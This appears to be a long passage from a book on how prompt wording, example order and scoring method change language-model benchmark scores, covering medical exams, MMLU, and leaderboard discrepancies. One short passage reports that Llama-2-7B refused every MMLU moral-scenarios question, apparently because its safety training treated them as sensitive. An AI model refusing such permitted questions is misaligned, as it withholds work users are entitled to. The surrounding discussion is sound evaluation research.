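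"Can large language models reason about medical questions?" tested 30 prompts on 100 practice questions with InstructGPT, looking for a better wording than "Let's think step by step". The scores ranged from 31% to 48%. "Let's derive the differential diagnosis step by step" tied for first place at 48%, against 40% for the plain wording. On the 1,273 test questions, however, the plain wording scored 47.1% and the medical wording 45.1%. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of the 30 prompts was probably lucky.

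InstructGPT also chose some answer letters more often than others. With the direct prompt, it chose D 414 times and A 155 times, and the pattern was similar after the researchers shuffled the options.

In 2023 they added open models, including Meta's Llama 2 in a base version and a chat version. Here the five-shot prompt also asked for a chain of thought, so the comparison changes two things at once:

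| Llama 2 | Base, no examples | Base, five with reasoning | Chat, no examples | Chat, five with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 26.1% | 34.1% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| 13 billion | 31.1% | 40.0% | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| 70 billion | 43.4% | 57.4% | 42.3% | 43.4% |

Liévin and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may weaken a model's ability to learn from examples. Results for the largest models fit this, since examples raised the base version's score by 14 points and the chat version's by 1. But at 13 billion parameters the chat version gained more than the base version, so I would not put much weight on the suggestion.

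### GPT-4 with no examples and with five

In March 2023, Nori, King and colleagues tested GPT-4 with deliberately simple prompts in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. Each prompt contained a one-line heading, the question, the options and the cue "Answer:". The five-shot version added five random solved questions from the same dataset, drawn afresh for each test question. The researchers also raised the probability of the answer letters so much that the model could reply with nothing else. As with likelihood scoring, examples could therefore raise the score only by changing which letter the model chose.

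The team also had access to GPT-4-base, the base model behind GPT-4. Besides MedQA, the table includes MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a claim and accepts yes, no or maybe. Each cell gives the score without examples and then with five, in percent:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, four options | 50.8 → 53.6 | 78.9 → 81.4 | 84.5 → 86.1 |
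| MedQA, five options | 44.6 → 47.1 | 74.7 → 78.6 | 81.4 → 82.3 |
| MedMCQA | 50.1 → 51.0 | 69.5 → 72.4 | 73.4 → 73.7 |
| PubMedQA | 71.6 → 60.2 | 75.2 → 74.4 | 80.4 → 77.4 |

Adding examples raised GPT-4's score on four-option MedQA by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error for comparing two separate scores, about 3.1 points. On 2,173 official USMLE practice questions, examples raised its score from 83.8% to 86.7%, which is outside the smaller margin for that set. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised scores on licensing questions about ten times as much as adding examples did.

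GPT-4-base gained less than GPT-4 on all three exams where examples helped. This would be expected if examples mainly show a base model the answer format, since the program already forces the model to answer with a letter. On PubMedQA, examples lowered every score, and GPT-3.5 lost 11.4 points. Five random examples can easily over-represent one of the three possible answers, and the models may have favored the more frequent answer, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-3, but nobody tested that here.

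Having experts choose the examples made little difference to GPT-4's scores on MedQA. On the four-option version, GPT-4 scored 82.3% with examples that a panel of clinicians had chosen for an earlier Google study and 81.4% with random ones. On the five-option version, it scored slightly higher with the random examples.

### Medprompt step by step

Eight months later, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, tried to get the best score they could from prompting alone. Their method, Medprompt, begins with a preparation stage in which GPT-4 answers each training question and writes out its reasoning. If the answer matches the key, the program stores the question with that reasoning; otherwise it discards the question. This filter removes reasoning that led to a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that happened to reach the right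 one.

The program also stores an embedding of each question, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, the measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each test question then goes through four steps:

1. The program computes the question's embedding and finds the five stored questions most similar to it.
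2. It puts those five into the prompt, with GPT-4's reasoning and answers, followed by the test question.
3. It runs the prompt five times and shuffles the options of the test question before each run.
4. It takes the option that GPT-4 chose most often.

Shuffling the answer options counters letter preferences like InstructGPT's. A model that leans towards D when it cannot identify the answer will spread its votes over different options as their order changes, but if it can identify the right drug, it will vote for that drug under any letter.

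Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, the first score above 90%. To see where the gain came from, the team added the techniques one at a time:

| Technique added | Gain on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | 2.2 points |
| Chain of thought | 3.4 points |
| Vote over shuffled options | 2.2 points |
| Twenty examples and eleven runs, instead of five and five | 0.4 points |

Another of their experiments gives an estimate of how much choosing examples by similarity helped. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with five fixed examples, its own reasoning and no voting. Adding 2.2 points for the vote gives 89.1%, which leaves about 1 point for similarity. The estimate is rough because it combines two experiments, but it suggests that the most elaborate part of the method contributed the least.

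The source of the reasoning mattered more. Five fixed examples with reasoning written by clinicians gave a score of 83.8%, 3.1 points lower than the same set-up with reasoning written by GPT-4. Nori and colleagues note that GPT-4's explanations were longer and more detailed, and suggest that these may suit the model better.

They warn that the gains depend on the order in which they added the techniques. For example, reasoning might add less if voting were already in place. A fairer division would average each technique's gain over every possible order, which needs many more runs. Some of the 8.8-point difference between Medprompt's 90.2% and the 81.4% that GPT-4 had scored in March may also come from a newer model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) later explained that the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023.

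Overfitting looks like a smaller worry. The team set aside a random 20% of every dataset and did not look at it until the prompt was final. Across nine medical datasets, Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the rest. It also beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 points on exams outside medicine, in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing. Microsoft later ran it on all of MMLU.

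### Examples and o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its hidden chain of thought is roughly what Medprompt's examples had been designed to bring out. The 2024 paper compared it with earlier models:

| Exam | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
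| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 5.8 points higher on MedQA than the previous generation did with its best prompting. It did not score higher on every test, as the last row shows.

The researchers then tried Medprompt's components on o1-preview, running each prompt three times because its replies vary. Five examples significantly lowered its MedQA score. On the other exams, the effect of examples was mixed but negative on average. A longer instruction written for medical questions helped slightly. Only voting across shuffled orders of the answer options raised the score on every exam. In the same study, few-shot prompting raised GPT-4o's MedQA score from 84.4% to about 88%.

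Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused o1-preview, and they point out that OpenAI's guide warns against putting too much retrieved material into the model's prompts. They did not test this explanation. My own guess is that the examples in their five-shot template, which end in a bare answer letter, might lead the model to think for less time. The same paper found that accuracy tended to rise when a prompt drew out more reasoning. Counting the reasoning tokens with and without examples would show whether this guess is right.

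### Medical exams in 2025 and 2026

Most recent medical comparisons measure how well current models score with one prompt and no examples, so they cannot show how examples affect these models or whether the o1-preview result holds for them.

- *MedPRMBench* (2026) told each model to act as a medical expert and output only a letter. GPT-5.4 scored 92.1% on MedQA, DeepSeek-R1 89.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 87.4%. All three are below o1-preview's 96.0% from 2024, which says more about differences in set-up than about medical knowledge.
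- Siam, Varela and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, gave 376 official sample questions to four models. They asked "Are you sure?" after each reply and marked the answer that followed, so their scores include the effect of a second chance.
- Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models an identical prompt in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the best MedQA score, 94.7%.

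*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a paper on when medical models should decline to answer, includes few-shot prompts. However, its chain-of-thought prompt is a poor test of reasoning because it instructs the model to explain its reasoning step by step but then requires only the option as output.

It is still unclear whether examples hurt current reasoning models on medical exams. The nearest recent evidence comes from other subjects, where Preet and colleagues found no prompting technique that reliably changed the scores of models set to reason. That agrees with the finding that examples no longer helped o1-preview, but not with the finding that they lowered its scores.

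For a radiology comparison from November 2026, *Enhancing medical education with AI*, Bakhsh and Ageely (2026) wrote 120 new questions for fourth-year medical students, half of them with an image. They gave the questions to seven chatbots through the ordinary consumer interfaces, with one attempt each and a single zero-shot prompt, "Choose the correct answer for the following question". The chatbots averaged 95.2% on the text questions and 64.5% on the image questions.

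Because the questions were new, the chatbots could not have memorised them, and the scores are a fair estimate of what a student would get by just pasting in such questions. Bakhsh and Ageely call the result a baseline, not a ceiling. A better prompt might raise any of the scores, by different amounts for different chatbots.

The evidence for the ranking is also weaker than it looks. Claude 4 got 104 questions right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 90. The test statistic for this pair implies that exactly one of the two was right on 26 questions, and that Claude was right on 20 of those. Taken alone, this difference has a p-value of about 0.011, but there were 21 pairs of chatbots to compare, and no difference between any two was significant after correction for that. The comparison between text and image questions is also confounded, because the text questions were entered ten at a time and the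 image questions one at a time, but the gap is so large that I doubt this explains much of it.

### Reasoning, ceilings and seen questions

o1-preview may not need examples of reasoning because it reasons by itself. This fits the Medprompt figures, in which chain of thought gave the largest single gain. It explains less well why plain examples, which had added 2.2 points, also stopped helping, and it does not explain why they lowered scores.

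Examples could also look useless because scores are near their ceiling. At 96.0%, o1-preview got about 51 MedQA questions wrong, and some of those have faulty answer keys or missing information, as Google researchers had already found. Scores had not risen by September 2026, when the best results were 94.7% on MedQA and 83.8% on MedMCQA, where o1-preview had scored 83.9% two years earlier. Nananukul and Kejriwal say that only the licensing questions, MedQA, are saturated. The best MedMCQA score is 10 points above that of 2023 but 6 points below the experts' 90%. MedMCQA scores also look flat since 2024, although Nananukul and Kejriwal used a sample of 1,000 questions and the earlier study used the full set.

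I think examples no longer raise these scores in large part because the scores are already near the ceiling. That could hide a gain, but it can't explain the significant drop on MedQA, which must have some other cause.

The remaining possibility is that the models had seen the questions in training, in which case examples would add little. Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. If that gap applies to the best models, familiarity adds about 2 points to their overall score (a quarter of 7.4). The true effect may be smaller, since easy questions are probably easier to reconstruct, or larger, since a model may have seen questions that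 it cannot reconstruct.

The Japanese exam is stronger evidence because Japan held it in February 2024, after the cutoff for o1-preview's training data. The model still got 98.2% of the 275 questions right without any examples, so memorisation can't be the main reason for its high scores. We can't learn much about the effect of examples from this result, because the model missed only five questions without them.

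Reasoning is therefore the best available explanation for the harm, but the evidence comes from one early model. GPT-4o and o1-preview differ in much more than whether they reason, and GPT-4o had more room to improve. A better experiment would run one model with and without reasoning, each with zero and five examples, on new questions that it often gets wrong. Bakhsh and Ageely's text questions would be too easy for this, but their image questions would be suitable. Removing the answer choices could also work. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did that, the average score on the same questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, which leaves plenty of room for examples to help or hurt.

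## One exam under four scoring set-ups and five example orders

Most of the medical comparisons changed both the model and the set-up, so they can't show how much the set-up alone affects the score. Verma measured this by giving the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four set-ups to Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba that can either answer at once or reason first.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples, letter extracted from the written reply | 77.2% |
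| Chat template, five examples, letter extracted from the written reply | 75.2% |
| Plain text without a chat template, five examples, most probable letter | 75.8% |
| Chat template, most probable letter at the first position of the reply | 21.1% |

The top three scores lie within 2 points of each other, and each has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. Using five examples may have lowered the model's score by 2 points or not changed it, and only the item-by-item results could show which. Many neighbouring models on a leaderboard also differ by 2 points or less.

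The last score, 21.1%, is 56.1 points below the best one. It is also almost three standard errors below chance, since random guesses on 1,000 four-option items average 25% with a standard error of 1.4 points. A program that picked the same letter nearly every time could easily score this low, because its score would be close to the share of items whose correct answer is that letter.

### Why the first position held no answer

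A chat template moves the expected answer from the token after "Answer:" to the first token of the reply. "Answer:" stays in the user's message, and what a model writes first in its reply depends on its training. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes Qwen3's template. If the user switches reasoning off, the template inserts an empty reasoning section, and a letter can plausibly come next. If reasoning is on, the model may reason first, in which case its first token opens the reasoning section and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later.

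The four letters then share only a small part of the probability, as in the planet question, and "A" has an advantage because it is also an English word that often starts a sentence. Verma attributes the 21.1% to a prompt format that did not reliably put the answer at the scored position. Verma did not isolate the mechanism, so the details for Qwen3 are an inference from its template.

Spaces can cause a similar failure. Many models have separate tokens for "C" with and without a space in front. The version with a space is natural after "Answer:" in plain text, but a chat reply normally starts without a space. According to the guide to lm-evaluation-harness, the program therefore drops the space when it applies a chat template. If it kept the space, it would compare four tokens that the model rarely writes at that point.

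The 21.1% doesn't measure Qwen3-14B's knowledge, because the same weights got 77.2% of the same questions right. Under the broken set-up, a model could score around 25% whether it had the knowledge to answer every question or none of them. The smaller GPT-3 models also scored about 25% on MMLU, probably because they lacked the knowledge or could not use the format. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Adding up the probabilities of the four letters, as Guo and colleagues recommend, would reveal this kind of set-up failure before anyone published the score.

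One fix for models that answer directly is to write the first words of the reply for them, and lm-evaluation-harness has a setting for this.

### Other models and other gaps

Verma tested two more models with the same two methods, scoring written replies and scoring letter probabilities at the first position after a chat template. The gap was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points on Mistral-7B. The plan for these replications called for 500 questions, on which 1.6 points is 8 questions, so Mistral may have no gap. In a separate test by Verma, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.7% on MMLU. If its gap runs in the same direction as Qwen's, first-position scoring would give it about 45%. That is far above chance, so its letter probabilities would still be quite informative about the answer, unlike Qwen's.

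An earlier experiment helps explain why the gap varies so much. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, asked four instruction-tuned models for a single letter, without examples. They scored both the most probable first letter and the answer that the model went on to write. They also counted how often the two disagreed:

| Model | First letter | Written answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
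| Gemma-7B | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Mistral usually began its reply with the letter, as instructed. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama models always began with a space token. When the researchers read the letter at a later position for Gemma and Llama, the results became slightly more stable under changes to the question but remained less stable than the written answers. Mistral's small gap is consistent with the small gap Verma found in a later version of the model.

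A model scored on its written answers can lose marks by refusing to answer. Wang and colleagues reported in *My Answer is C* that Llama-2-7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, apparently because its safety training treated them as sensitive. It therefore scored zero when they marked its text, whereas first-letter scoring always yields an answer. Marking refusals wrong is defensible because a user would see them too, but the resulting score doesn't measure knowledge of ethics.

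Which scoring method gives the higher score can also depend on the model. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) scored models on a cybersecurity exam both by token probabilities and from generated answers. Gemma-4 got 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% from its written answers, while Qwen3.6 got 59.2% and 85.9%. Gemma-4 therefore leads by 27 points under the first method and trails by 40 under the second, so no fixed correction could reconcile the two rankings.

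A bad extraction rule can distort a score as much as a bad scoring position. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), one model scored 20.8% on a civics exam when a pattern-matching rule searched its replies for a letter, and 93.9% when the rule read a marked box for the final answer. The model had kept writing after its answer, and the first rule once extracted a "W", which was not an option. The benchmark's developers now publish each accuracy alongside the share of replies that the program could read.

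They also warn against the seemingly fair compromise of reading the box where a model used one and applying the lenient pattern where it did not. When they scored replies this way, a model that used the box on 6% of items ranked two places above one that used it on 95%, partly because the lenient rule marked most of the first model's replies.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) makes a broader comparison across 12 models. For each model, the researchers took the items it got right under a reference set-up and counted how many it still got right under every variant of one element. On average, the models still got 60% of those items right under every option order, 40% under every prompt format, and 31% under both generation and likelihood scoring. This measure is strict because a single broken variant can remove most of the items from the count. In Verma's experiment, the set-up that scored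 21.1% would by itself leave at most 27% of the items answered correctly under the set-up that scored 77.2%. The figures therefore show how badly a carelessly chosen set-up can mislead, but they probably overstate the difference between two set-ups that somebody has checked.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

The problem is older than chat templates. In 2023 Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, with a testing program from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI. Users noticed that the leaderboard listed an MMLU score of about 49% for LLaMA-65B, a Meta base model and one of the strongest open models at the time, although Meta had published about 64%.

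Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to three programs that all claimed to run MMLU. All three used five examples, and their prompts differed only in details such as a heading that named the subject or the word "Choices:" before the options. The marking differed much more:

- The original program by Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities of the four letters only.
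- HELM, a testing program from Stanford, required the correct letter to be the model's most probable next token out of its whole vocabulary.
- EleutherAI's harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of full answers, meaning each letter followed by the text of its option.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
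| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B was third under the first two programs and first under the harness. Falcon-7B was last under the original program and fifth under the harness, ahead of LLaMA-7B. Scoring the full answers lowered the strong models' scores and raised the weak models' scores, which narrowed the range from 38 points to 19. GPT-NeoX-20B scored near chance whenever it had to pick a letter, as it did on Biderman and colleagues' lettered science questions, and did somewhat better when the option text was scored.

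The original program and HELM agreed to within 2.4 points on every model, even though HELM was stricter. After five solved examples, these base models evidently gave a letter the highest probability on most questions, so HELM's extra requirement rarely mattered. With a chat template, a letter may no longer get the highest probability.

Contributors to the harness then rewrote its MMLU test to resemble the original and reproduce its numbers, and Hugging Face began re-running the whole leaderboard with the new version. This convention made the scores comparable but did not show which method is best. Hugging Face considered choosing whichever program gave the highest average score and thought that this would favour the original, although in its own table HELM's average is slightly higher than the original's, at 42.6% against 42.3%. Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four answer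 letters gives weak models too much help.

Hugging Face soon dropped MMLU from the leaderboard. Its *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced a second version with harder exams because models had caught up with baseline human performance on MMLU and other tests. That version started in June 2024, and Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as archived after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

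### Where the question of example order came from

Hugging Face also noted that the three programs might present the same five examples in different orders, but did not pursue this. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, had already shown that order could greatly affect accuracy. They placed four labelled sentences from film reviews before each test sentence and tried all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. On a task with two labels, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others gave about 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

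Good orders did not carry over between models. With the same order, the largest GPT-2 scored 88.7% and the next size down scored 51.6%. The rank correlation between the orders' scores on the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was only 0.05. On film reviews, order mattered less for the larger of these two GPT-3 models, with the standard deviation of scores across orders falling from 10.7 points to 0.6. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, however, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

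Most of the bad orders had the same symptom, which was that the model gave nearly every sentence the same label. Lu and colleagues turned this into a way of choosing an order without labelled data. They let the model write sample inputs, had it label them under each order, and computed the entropy of the labels

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the share of inputs that received label v. An order under which the model labels 95 of 100 sentences "positive" has an entropy of 0.20, while an even split has 0.69, the maximum for two labels. Choosing orders with high entropy improved accuracy by 13% on average, in relative terms, over eleven classification tasks. The correction proposed by Zhao and colleagues raised accuracy as well, but the differences between orders remained large.

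### Five orders on Qwen3-8B

Verma took the question to MMLU with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same family. The five examples and the 1,000 questions stayed the same, and only the order of the examples changed. The numbers in the left column identify the examples by their place in the source:

| Order of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 35.8% |
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 0 | 48.0% |
| 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 | 51.0% |
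| 4, 2, 3, 0, 1 | 68.9% |
| 4, 1, 3, 0, 2 | 69.8% |

The range is 34.0 points, over ten times the margin of error of any one score. Verma does not state how the answers were scored in this experiment, and the book's register of datasets lists only "generation or log-likelihood" for MMLU. The note on the results mentions greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable token. That setting matters only when a model writes a reply, so generate-and-parse is more likely.

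The missing detail matters because something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered these scores. Qwen3-8B scored about 70% with its best example order, so it can find the right option for most of the questions. Qwen3-14B scored about 75% with five examples under both working set-ups. Size may explain a few points of difference between the two models, but it cannot explain why Qwen3-8B loses half its score when the same examples appear in source order.

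Unreadable replies could explain the 35.8% that Verma measured under the source order. If half of the replies contained no letter where the program looked for one, and the other half were as accurate as under the best order, the score would be 34.9%. If the program compared letter probabilities instead, some orders might have made the model favour one letter, as happened with Lu and colleagues' film reviews.

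The cybersecurity audit is a precedent for examples changing whether a scoring program finds a model's answer. It gave ten models the same questions with no examples, with four examples, and with a request for reasoning, and its program read only the last line of each reply. Scores for the same model differed by up to 40 points between these prompts, with a median difference of 7 points.

Other measurements found that example order had a much smaller effect on MMLU scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested 15 models with ten sets of eight examples, each in ten random orders. They measured order sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy over the ten orders of each set, averaged over the ten sets. On MMLU it was between 0.7 and 1.9 points for 14 of the models and 5.3 points for Gemma-3-27B, with a median of 1.1 over all 15. For comparison, the standard deviation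 of Verma's five scores is 14.5 points.

The highest and lowest of five random draws from a bell curve differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a typical model in that study would score 2 to 3 points higher with the best of five orders than with the worst. In a smaller test on MMLU subsets, Hugging Face compared two orders of the same five examples under eight prompt layouts and found differences of up to 3 points.

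The order of the examples caused the differences between Verma's five scores, since nothing else changed. But the effect is so much larger than in the other studies that the scoring path probably magnified it. The path probably also held all five scores below 75%. Neither explanation can be confirmed while the path is unknown.

The five orders tested on one model show that order can move a score by 34 points under some set-up. The full set of 120 possible orders must span at least that range, but five orders are a poor guide to the typical effect. If they were random draws, a sixth would have a one-in-three chance of scoring outside their range. The source order scored lowest of the five, which would happen by chance one time in five, so the result is no reason to avoid source orders in general. Both of the best orders begin with example 4 and none of the others do, but that may be a coincidence.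 Testing it would require running more of the 24 orders that begin with that example. Verma presents the 34 points as an observed range and expects a replication to reproduce the direction of the effect, not its size.

Researchers could instead search for a good order, though this takes extra computation. Li and colleagues scored 128 orders on 1,000 practice questions and used the best one on the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from an average of 33.7% to 34.6%. The best orders for one set of mathematics problems did no better than random ones on another, so each exam may need its own search.

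Checking Verma's result directly would take less work. Running the same five orders through both working set-ups, plain-text likelihood scoring and generation with a verified extraction rule, would show whether the 34-point difference remains. Counting the unreadable replies and the letters chosen under each order would show how the points were lost.

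## Many templates on one exam, MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Verma tried five orders on one model, but measuring how much a prompt usually changes a score requires many templates and many models on the same questions. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on all 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 templates, for a total of about 21 million answers. A program generated the templates by swapping separators, spaces and similar layout details, most of which a human candidate would hardly notice.

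### Small spreads over the exam, large ones within subjects

The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a set of templates. Over the whole exam, Polo and colleagues found smaller spreads than others had reported on other tasks, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct was the best model with every template. Within single subjects, most models had an average spread of about 10 points.

The size of the subjects could account for much of this difference. Suppose a model is undecided on a fifth of the questions and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of those right under any template, so that no template is better than another. In a subject with 100 questions, the 20 undecided ones give the score a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.25), or 2.2 points. With 100 templates, the highest and lowest scores would be about 5 standard deviations apart, a spread of about 11 points. Over all 14,042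 questions, the standard deviation would be 0.19 points and the spread about 1 point.

Pure coin tossing would also mean that a template's success in one subject said nothing about its success in the next. Polo and colleagues checked this with Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings of the same things agree. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Here is an invented case in which three subjects each rank four templates from best (1) to worst (4):

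| Template | Law | Physics | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| T | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the subjects agreed perfectly, the totals would be as far apart as possible, at 3, 6, 9 and 12. If they disagreed thoroughly, all the totals would be close to the average, 7.5. W compares the actual distances from that average with the largest possible ones:

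W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings, n is the number of templates, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. In the example, S is 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35, so W is 420/540, or about 0.78.

Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, or about 0.02 for 57 subjects. The instruction-tuned Gemma-7B had a W of 0.45 and the base model Mistral-7B had 0.35, so for these two models some templates did work better across many subjects. The top templates for both contained many commas. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a W of only 0.10, and Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, had 0.06. All four values are above chance, but how well a template works for Llama-3-70B-Instruct in law is a poor predictor of how well it works in physics.

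The models also agreed only weakly on which templates were better. When the 100 templates were ranked by each of the 15 models' scores in a subject, the highest W for any subject was around 0.25, compared with 0.07 for random rankings. A W of 0.25 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.2 between two models' rankings. Templates that differed in one feature did not reliably score closer together than templates that differed in several, so a template's format did not help predict its score. Testing all 15 models with one fixed template therefore favors some of them over others.

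### Estimating the distribution from a few runs

Running every template on every question costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary evaluation. Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the whole distribution of scores from a small part of that work:

1. The program picks pairs of a template and a question, balanced so that each template and each question comes up about equally often.
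2. It runs the model on those pairs only and records right or wrong.
3. It fits a statistical model that gives each template i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ.
4. It uses the fitted values to predict the answers that it did not run, and computes a score for each template.

The fitted model comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare candidates who sat different questions:

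P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

A template with a quality of 0.5 has a 73% chance of success on a question with a difficulty of −0.5 and a 27% chance on one with a difficulty of 1.5. A template's estimated score is the average of its share of right answers on the questions the program ran and its mean predicted chance on the rest, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

The method fits a statistical model because there are too few runs to compare raw scores reliably. With 200 runs spread over 100 templates, each template is tested on two questions, so its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and scores would vary widely even if all the templates were equally good. The statistical model estimates each question's difficulty from every template tested on it. In the better versions of the method, which represent each template as an embedding of 25 numbers, results for one template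 also inform the estimates for templates with similar text.

Polo and colleagues found that 200 runs, or 0.88% of the full grid for an average MMLU subject, were enough to estimate the median score accurately, while the extremes needed more. They report that good estimates require the equivalent of two to four ordinary evaluations. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts might get, and the 5th percentile as what an unlucky or inexperienced user might get.

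Percentiles have another advantage over the spread, because the spread grows with the number of templates tried. If template scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected spread is 3.1 points with 10 templates, 3.9 with 24 and 5.0 with 100. Two studies can therefore report different spreads for the same model only because one tested more templates. Whatever the estimation method, someone still has to decide which templates belong in the pool, as Polo and colleagues acknowledge.

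### Why MMLU-Pro moves less

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared MMLU-Pro, the harder exam, with the original MMLU under 24 prompts that they considered reasonable. They varied the prompt's style in general, not only its punctuation, which may be why they found larger effects on the whole of MMLU than Polo and colleagues did.

| | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread over 24 prompts | 4 to 5 points | about 2 points |
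| Largest spread for any model | 10.98 points | 3.74 points |
| Options per question | 4 | 9.47 on average, at most 10 |
| Gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | about 1 point | about 9 points |

Wang and colleagues did not test which difference between the exams shrinks the spread. One likely candidate is the number of options, since having more of them reduces the luck in guessing. A guess among four options has a 0.25 probability of being right and a variance of 0.1875, while a guess among ten has a variance of 0.09, so the standard deviation falls by about 30 percent. If all the movement came from guesses, this would reduce a spread of 4.5 points to about 3.1, which would account for a little over half of the observed drop.

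Reasoning may account for some of the rest. The standard MMLU-Pro prompt includes five solved examples with written reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 72.6% with it, compared with 53.5% when answering directly. On MMLU, reasoning raised its score by only 1.5 points. A model that works through a lens problem step by step probably reaches the same number however the prompt is worded, while a model that must pick a letter immediately may rely on superficial cues. This explanation holds only if the 24 prompts all kept the request for reasoning.

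Cleaning the questions should also have made scores less sensitive to the prompt. Among the questions taken from MMLU, expert reviewers found 350 wrong answers and 385 questions unfit for the exam, for example because they lacked necessary information. When a question has no defensible answer, a model has little basis for choosing one option over another, so a trivial change to the prompt can change its choice.

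Another step in building the exam should have had the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues ran eight fairly small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. A model is likely to get those questions right under almost any prompt, so removing them leaves a larger share of questions on which its answer changes with the prompt. The other changes must have more than made up for this.

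For weaker models, the spread is smaller on MMLU-Pro partly because their scores are lower. Llama-3-8B scored 66.6% on MMLU with direct answers and 35.4% on MMLU-Pro with reasoning. If its spreads were typical, they would be about 7 percent of its score on MMLU and 6 percent on MMLU-Pro.

These figures are all far below the differences of up to 76 points that made prompt sensitivity widely known. Sclar and colleagues found those differences in 2023 by varying only the formatting of prompts with solved examples, on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks. Polo and colleagues, who recount the result, generated their templates in the same way, so the way of generating templates cannot explain the gap. But the 76-point figure is a maximum over many tasks and models, which is bound to be larger than a typical value, and averaging over 57 subjects smooths out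 the variation within each one. Both teams found that the templates that worked well for one model were mostly not those that worked well for another.

### When a spread changes a ranking

Whether the spread in scores across templates affects the ranking depends on the gap between the models and on whether their scores change together. If a bad template lowered every model's score by 3 points, the ranking would stay the same. But the templates that work well mostly differ from model to model, so the scores change more or less independently.

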